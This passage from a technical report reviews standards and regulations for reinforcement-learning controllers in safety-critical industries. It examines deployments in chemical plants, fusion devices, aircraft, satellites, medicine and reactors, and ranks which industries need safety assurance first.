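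The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI fits into functional safety. It classifies AI technology by whether existing standards are sufficient, extra methods can fill the gaps, or no known methods can. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that could only affect one indirectly, as the vessel's policy does. The report gives guidance rather than requirements and has no separate rules for RL. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the successor, ISO 22440, as a draft.

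For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in general and calls for an assurance argument. Much of its detail concerns datasets, so developers who train a driving policy in a simulator have to adapt it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a technology, a test method or a pass mark. Developers can apply it to an RL policy without special provisions. Because of this flexibility, it relies heavily on the assessor to notice gaps, such as the limited evidence behind the 96% target in Sivakumar's case.

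### Medical devices and nuclear plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for updates. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, applies to machine learning generally and doesn't set separate requirements for RL.

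For a learned controller in a drug pump, the plan might allow retraining on new patient records but keep the maximum dose fixed. Every new version would have to pass the same tests in each patient group. The plan would not cover a new drug. Such a plan works well with periodic retraining. The guidance also allows for automatic updates, but a controller that changed after every dose would need an automatic test of every change.

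Similarly, under the AI Act, future changes that a provider describes in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but no detailed rules. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators issued a joint paper in which the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper is not binding and has no separate requirements for RL. A reactor operator who wanted to use a learned controller would still have to satisfy the existing nuclear safety rules.

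### Should RL have its own rules?

The main reason for technology-neutral rules is that an overflowing vessel hurts people equally whether an engineer or a learning algorithm wrote the controller. V1 applies to both kinds of controller, and it would make little sense to let a hand-written controller fail more often.

Rules based on the training method are also easy to get around. If a regulator accepts supervised learning but not RL, a developer can train a policy with RL, record its actions, and train a second network to copy them. The second network appears to comply because it learned from labelled examples, but it may repeat every mistake of the first. A regulator could catch this by asking who showed that the labels were correct. The ACAS Xu networks were trained to copy a table that designers had calculated, but an RL agent could in principle learn very similar networks, and a proof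 about the finished network would work the same way for either.

Supporters of RL-specific rules reply that existing rules are often less neutral than they look. Aviation software standards require engineers to show that their tests have exercised every part of the code. This can expose untested branches in a hand-written program, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can exercise all of a neural network, so full coverage provides almost no evidence. Similarly, requirements for correct labels are written for systems that have labels. A developer could satisfy the wording of both without examining the simulator or the reward, which are major sources of error in RL.

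Rules should set the same limits on harm for every controller, but the evidence they require should depend on how the controller could go wrong. Regulators therefore need specific guidance on simulators, rewards and closed-loop tests. They should apply this guidance to any policy that originally came from RL, including a copy.

### Which texts require consistency or efficiency?

Several regulations and standards require some form of consistency, but they address efficiency mainly where it affects safety. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls for engineers to check memory use and worst-case execution time. IEC 61511 requires a response time for each safety function. The AI Act calls for standards that help reduce the energy used by AI systems, which covers the computer but not the process it controls.

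| Text | Is RL covered? | Consistency | Efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Yes, in draft | Across the operating domain | Not a general aim | Learning assurance, tests, analysis |
| NPA 2025-07 | Not yet | Follows the AI Act | Not a general aim | General AI assurance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Separate report due in 2027 | Still in draft | Still in draft | Still in draft |
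| FAA roadmap | Frozen policies not excluded | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | Issue paper and supporting tests |
| AI Act | Yes | Throughout the lifecycle | Energy used by the AI, through standards | Tests against preset thresholds, documentation |
| IEC 61511 | No separate rules | Through limits on failure rates | Response time of safety functions | Failure data, analysis, tests |
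| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No separate rules | Guidance only | Guidance only | Suggested methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No separate rules | Through safety requirements | Where it affects safety | Assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | No separate rules | Through the safety case | Where it affects safety | Safety case |
| FDA change plans | No separate rules | After each planned change | Not a general aim | Tests set out in the plan |
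| Joint nuclear principles | No separate rules | Guidance only | Guidance only | Existing nuclear safety case |

None of these texts would set a limit on the vessel's pump energy like the one in V4. V3, which requires 99% of batches to finish on time, would count as a safety requirement only if an unfinished batch were dangerous. The plant's owners would have to write both requirements into their contract with the developer.

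## Which industries need this assurance first?

Chemical and gas plants need assurance first, because they handle substances that can kill people and some already use RL controllers in routine production. Drug dosing, power grids, nuclear reactors and airliners need assurance before they can use RL controllers. RL has also controlled cars, fighter aircraft, fusion devices and satellites, but mostly in short trials. Some data centres use RL for cooling, where a failure seldom hurts anyone.

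### Four criteria

- Use: RL already acts on real equipment.
- Harm: a failure could kill or seriously injure people, or destroy equipment that is very expensive to replace.
- No way back: there is no safe state for a backup to reach, or people can't correct a mistake in time.
- Law: a duty to show that the controller is safe applies now or will start within about two years.

The first criterion needs the most checking because companies and journalists call many kinds of software "AI". A controller counts here only if RL produced the policy and the policy's commands reached the physical system. A policy that advises an operator has less influence than one that controls equipment directly, and a policy that has run only in simulation has no record on real equipment.

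### Chemical and gas plants

The best-documented case is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies butadiene, a flammable gas that goes into synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers couldn't hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa replaced this work with an RL policy. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how they introduced it:

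1. The developers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it.
2. Engineers checked the policy's actions. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they trained it further.
3. For six months, the policy only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

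In January and February 2022, the policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. By 2026, RL had controlled the column in routine production for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager reported no problems caused by the model.

The companies claim that the policy reduced steam use by 40% compared with manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). The figure covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use, and it doesn't show how the policy compares with a better conventional controller. Changes in weather or raw materials could also explain part of the reduction, unless the companies allowed for them.

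If one frozen policy had run for all four years, about 35,000 hours, without a failure, ENEOS could rule out failure rates above about one in 12,000 hours. It would need 34 years of failure-free operating records to demonstrate a rate of one in 100,000 hours, the lowest that IEC 61511 lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system.

It is also unclear how much of the record comes from one policy. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer interview, describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the 35-day run and the shutdown that followed. Both accounts could be true if the old version still worked and the developers chose to improve it. Even so, the 35-day run would have tested a different policy from the one used afterward.

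In the same interview, a staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators later came to trust it, but their calls point to a weakness in human backup. If a policy routinely does surprising things, an operator can't easily tell a clever command from a dangerous one. It is safer to give operators a measurable limit, such as a liquid level at which they must take over.

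The second case involves a more poisonous substance, hydrogen sulphide, which can kill at low concentrations. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated RL agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where liquids called amines take hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The developers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa claims initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, but says a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement gives no failure rates.

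Both plants keep separate protection, which greatly reduces the danger. But as with the heated vessel, the policy's failure rate still determines how often that protection has to work. RL may also spread to more hazardous processes. ENEOS staff want to use it next in polymerisation, where reactions release heat and can run out of control if cooling is inadequate.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

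In 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that software was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres, with average energy savings of about 30%. They describe neural networks that predict the effects of different settings and a search for the best settings within safety limits, which isn't clearly RL as this report uses the term. A clearer case is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in RL experiments at two other sites. Meta reported in 2024 that an RL pilot in its data centres had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%.

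All these figures come from the companies that developed the systems. The hazard is low because temperatures rise slowly enough for staff to return to ordinary control, and servers can shut down before they overheat. A hospital or vaccine store would need its own hazard analysis, because a cooling failure there could harm patients.

### Fusion experiments

A tokamak uses a ring of magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. If control fails, the plasma can hit the wall and damage the machine. Today's experiments put few people at risk, but their controllers often have to respond within milliseconds.

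Degrave, Felici and colleagues published the first well-known demonstration in 2022, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a policy in simulation, then used it to control all 19 magnetic coils of the Swiss tokamak TCV, updating the commands 10,000 times a second. TCV can sustain a plasma for only about three seconds.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a larger machine, DIII-D in San Diego. DIII-D normally calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic readings, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The learned policy instead turns the raw readings directly into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. It took over only towards the end of each discharge, so that a failure wouldn't spoil other scientists' experiments.

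In one early test, the policy ran for three seconds and kept the plasma's centre on target. But the plasma was hotter than the one it had trained on, and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The researchers changed the training, and the new policies kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. The error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 discharges, so they leave out any larger errors just after the policy took over. NS Energy reports that Next Step Fusion, the company behind the work, still regards it as research and expects an operational system to take several more years.

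Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report tests on a Chinese machine with a more urgent control problem. Its plasma is unstable in the vertical direction, so without control a small displacement *z* grows exponentially:

$$z(t)=z(0)\,e^{\gamma t}$$

If the displacement doubles every 5 milliseconds, an error of 5 millimetres grows to 16 centimetres in 25 milliseconds. A focused human operator needs on the order of seconds to respond, according to a researcher quoted in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026).

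The RL controller took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable while it was active. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The existing controller was about as accurate but used the coils more.

Ten discharges without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. In an earlier set of 251 discharges on the same machine, about 29% ended because of uncontrolled vertical movement. Ten discharges are therefore barely enough to distinguish the RL controller from that history. Even this comparison assumes that the plasmas were equally difficult and that RL controlled each discharge from start to finish, which it did not.

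In September 2026, Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reported tests on DIII-D of PACMAN, a framework for running several learned models together. Hale lists five successful experiments, only one of which used an RL controller. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) had already described the tests in November 2025. The RL policy set the heating power to reach a target pressure and create a layer that keeps heat in. It had full control only within fixed limits on each command.

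PACMAN sends no command if an essential sensor fails or if two controllers disagree. The researchers acknowledge that sending no command can sometimes be more dangerous than sending a bad one, and suggest that a later version could shut the plasma down gradually. Setting separate limits on each command can also allow dangerous combinations of commands, as on the XQ-58A drone.

Other RL work at DIII-D aims to prevent damage. Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* describes a controller that learned to avoid tearing instabilities, which disrupt the magnetic field holding the plasma.

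### Aircraft, satellites and cars

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to be flown by experimental software. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA reported that machine-learning agents had flown it in 21 test flights, including mock dogfights with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA's announcement refers to machine learning in general, but RL was central to the programme, and an RL agent had won the programme's simulated contest in 2020.

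The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights. This shows that they could improve and reinstall the agents quickly, but it also means the 21 flights were not 21 tests of one frozen policy. Even if they had been, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 13%.

Airliners are much further from using RL. ACAS X uses a precomputed table instead, and Collins Aerospace's neural network only recommends an altitude. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will start with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

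The main evidence for satellites is a nine-minute manoeuvre on 30 October 2025, when a learned controller turned the small satellite InnoCube by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, according to IT Home's *The world's first AI satellite attitude control in orbit verification* (2025). When a wheel spins faster in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The University of Würzburg says the project team trained the controller with deep RL. *LeLaR* (2025), the project's own paper, describes the manoeuvre as the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based satellite attitude controller.

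The US Naval Research Laboratory had already used an RL policy in May 2025 to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves around inside the International Space Station. Astronauts can catch Astrobee if it goes off course, but nobody can reach a tumbling satellite, and ground staff may have to wait for it to pass over an antenna before they can send a correction.

RL has driven real cars since at least 2018. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall and colleagues let a car learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A safety driver took over whenever it made a mistake, and its reward was the distance it covered before each takeover. In November 2022, a research consortium put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into rush-hour traffic near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Jang and colleagues describe the RL controllers in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation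 Dampening*. Drivers still steered and could brake at any time.

The role of RL in commercial driverless cars is harder to establish. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers combined RL with imitation of human drivers and reduced failures in the most difficult simulated scenarios by 38%. But outsiders can't tell from this how much Waymo's taxis rely on RL, so the company's long safety record can't serve as evidence about RL controllers.

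### Grids, reactors and treatment

Most RL research on power grids takes place in simulation. In the French grid operator RTE's *Learning to Run a Power Network* contests, agents reroute power by switching connections at simulated substations. On a real grid, mistakes can spread quickly. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too, so a single bad command could contribute to a regional blackout.

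RL may have come closer to a real nuclear reactor in July 2026, but the reports are unclear. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, by moving an auxiliary control rod over a cloud connection. The reactor's safety systems could overrule any command.

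The team began with an automatic control loop, then added an RL model "running in software that simulates" the reactor's physics. This wording could mean that the RL policy chose the real rod's movements or that it controlled only the simulated reactor. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the RL model as itself simulating the reactor, in which case it would not be a controller. The experiment demonstrates remote control, but it is not clear evidence that RL has controlled a real fission reactor.

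Other work on RL for reactors is at an earlier stage. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which RL followed changes in power more accurately than a conventional controller with fixed settings. This is a fairly weak baseline, because engineers can adjust those settings as conditions change. Nuclear News' *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* (2025) reports that researchers on one microreactor study want extensive validation in more complex and realistic conditions before any commercial use.

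The best-known medical example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with drugs that narrow blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues used intensive care records to train the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends both doses every four hours. In a separate set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the policy's recommendations.

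This doesn't show that the policy would save lives, because patients who received very different doses may have been sicker to begin with. Few patients can have received the recommended treatment throughout. If doctors agree with the policy on half of their decisions, each decision is independent, and they make 12 decisions over 48 hours, only one patient in 4,096 gets the policy's doses every time. A database of 17,000 patients would contain about four such patients.

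Festor and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the same system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four dangerous kinds of dosing decision and checked how often the policy would have made them. The policy recommended three of the four less often than doctors did, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage these decisions and trained a safer version. This is a useful way to turn clinical hazards into requirements, but the assessment still relied on old records, which can't show how patients would have responded to the doses the policy recommended.

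### How do the industries compare?

In this table, 0 means a criterion doesn't apply, 1 means it partly applies, and 2 means it clearly applies. The scores are judgements based on the cases above and the legal dates in the previous section.

| Industry | Use | Harm | No way back | Law | What decides the "no way back" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gas plants | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Operators can resume control, and safety systems can stop the process |
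| Cars | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stopping is usually safe, but not in a fast lane |
| Fighter aircraft | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A safety pilot can't recover from every state |
| Fusion devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | People are too slow, and doing nothing can damage the machine |
| Satellites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A backup controller may work, but ground staff may be out of contact |
| Data-centre cooling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Staff have time to return to ordinary control |
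| Drug dosing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Giving and withholding a drug can both cause harm |
| Power grids | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Disconnecting equipment protects it but can spread a blackout |
| Nuclear reactors | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Control rods can stop the reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling |
| Airliners | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Pilots may have too little time near the ground |

Drug dosing scores 2 for "no way back" even when a doctor approves every dose. The doctor may not reliably recognise a wrong recommendation, because the best dose is uncertain and the effects may take hours to appear.

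It is better to use the first column to divide the industries into two groups and then rank each group separately. Adding up the scores would be a mistake. It would put drug dosing ahead of chemical plants, although no patient in the studies above received a dose because of an RL policy. It would also let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, as a reward function does.

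### Where is assurance needed soonest?

Among industries where RL already acts on real equipment, the order should be:

1. Chemical and gas plants
2. Cars
3. Fighter aircraft
4. Fusion devices
5. Satellites
6. Data-centre cooling

Chemical and gas plants need this assurance first because they use these controllers routinely and handle substances that can kill workers and people living nearby. They already have good safety engineering, so much of the work is extending existing hazard studies to cover the policy and its simulator. For a column like the one at Yokkaichi, a sensible first step would be to publish how often the policy reaches its limits in each season and which version was running.

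Cars come next because other road users haven't agreed to the risk. They would come first if a company disclosed that RL controls most of the driving in a large driverless fleet. Fighter aircraft are third because test flights use restricted airspace and trained pilots. Failures in fusion devices and satellites mainly damage the equipment itself. Cooling comes last despite its routine use, because its failures are usually mild and easy to correct.

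### Where must assurance exist before RL can be used?

For the other four industries, the order should be:

1. Drug dosing
2. Power grids
3. Nuclear reactors
4. Airliners

Drug dosing needs this assurance first because the evidence will probably take the longest to collect. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve closes and correct their simulator, but nobody can predict an individual patient's response to a drug with similar confidence. Researchers also can't give thousands of patients dangerous doses to find out. A cautious approach would be to run the policy alongside doctors without acting on its recommendations, then test it in a clinical trial with a fixed maximum dose.

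Power grids have better simulators and a legal deadline of December 2027, when the EU AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure start. Reactors and airliners could cause equally serious accidents, but their regulators already have to approve important changes to safety systems, so assurance work there can take longer without exposing the public to an unproven controller. Reactors need assurance before airliners because researchers have already connected remote control software to PUR-1, while Europe's first aviation rules for machine learning will leave out RL.

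### Should low-hazard industries come first?

There is a good argument for reversing the first list. Assurance methods for RL are new, and people make mistakes with new methods, which would be better made in a data centre than in a gas plant. Low-hazard industries can also collect evidence much faster. A thousand cooling systems running for a year would produce 8.8 million hours of records, about 250 times as many as the column at Yokkaichi produced in four years.

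Particle accelerators strengthen the argument because a policy can safely learn directly on some of them. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an experiment at the Karlsruhe storage ring, where RL agents learned to damp sideways oscillations of the particle beam. They learned from scratch on the real machine, which avoids the simulation gap, and chose each action within microseconds. At Fermilab, by contrast, researchers who wanted to regulate the power supply for an accelerator's magnets had trouble building an accurate physical simulator, so they trained a neural network on operating data to use instead.

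This is a good order for *introducing* RL, and the industries in the second list should follow it. A low-power research reactor is a much better place to start than a commercial power station. ENEOS applied the same principle within one plant by reviewing the policy's recommendations for six months before connecting it to the valves.

But starting with low-hazard industries is the wrong order for assurance where RL is already running. If safety engineers spent three years on data centres first, the gas plant would operate for those years with only the evidence it has now. Engineers could reuse what they learned from data centres about checking simulators, setting override thresholds and recording policy versions, but not the failure rate. The 8.8 million hours of cooling servers don't show what a different policy will do when hydrogen sulphide levels rise. Low-hazard projects also give engineers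 little practice in deriving limits from serious injuries, because they rarely need such limits.

Data centres and accelerators can test new methods while chemical plants apply established ones, such as hazard studies, independent shutdown systems and tests in each operating cell.

If nobody is using RL to run a commercial nuclear reactor, assurance work should start with gas plants before reactors, because it could prevent a gas plant accident this year. Research on reactor assurance should still begin early, because the worst reactor accident would be so severe.

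### When is conventional control the better choice?

Some industries may not need RL at all. The most common conventional controller is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which calculates its command *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the measurement:

$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds+K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

A PID controller's first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how quickly the error is changing. Engineers choose only three numbers, *K*ₚ, *K*ᵢ and *K*_d, whereas the DIII-D policy that Subbotin and colleagues describe has about 38,000 adjustable numbers. When a PID controller fails, engineers can usually work out why and which setting to change.

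Where a PID controller already performs well, a learned policy has to bring a substantial benefit to justify the extra assurance. ENEOS followed this rule and left its effective conventional controllers in place. The case for RL on EXL-50U is less clear. The existing controller leaves oscillations of about 5 centimetres in some plasma shapes, which would be valuable to reduce. But RL's published errors averaged a few millimetres, comparable with those of the existing controller, and don't show that RL reduces these oscillations. RL's lower coil use might still be worthwhile if the coils are close to their limits.

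Where engineers have good equations for a system, *model predictive control* (MPC) is often a better choice than RL. An MPC controller uses the equations to predict the effects of possible commands over the next few minutes or hours. It picks the best sequence of commands that stays within the limits, carries out the first one, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Engineers can write a temperature or power limit directly into the calculation rather than relying on a policy to have learned it.

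*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) gives an example from simulated nuclear power plants. The researchers trained a network to copy an MPC controller, which is imitation learning rather than RL. In one case, the required power was rising when the grid suddenly needed a rapid decrease, and the network could not handle the change safely. The researchers also tested a more cautious arrangement, in which the network only provides a starting point for the MPC calculation. A bad starting point may slow the calculation or lead to a less efficient command, but the MPC controller still checks the limits before it acts.

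RL is more attractive when the equations are poor, when MPC is too slow, or when skilled operators still have to make constant adjustments, as they did with the column at Yokkaichi. Before choosing RL, a plant should give its conventional controller as much care and computing time as the policy would get, then test both under the same disturbances. If RL saves a few per cent of the steam bill, retesting the policy after every retraining could easily cost more than that.
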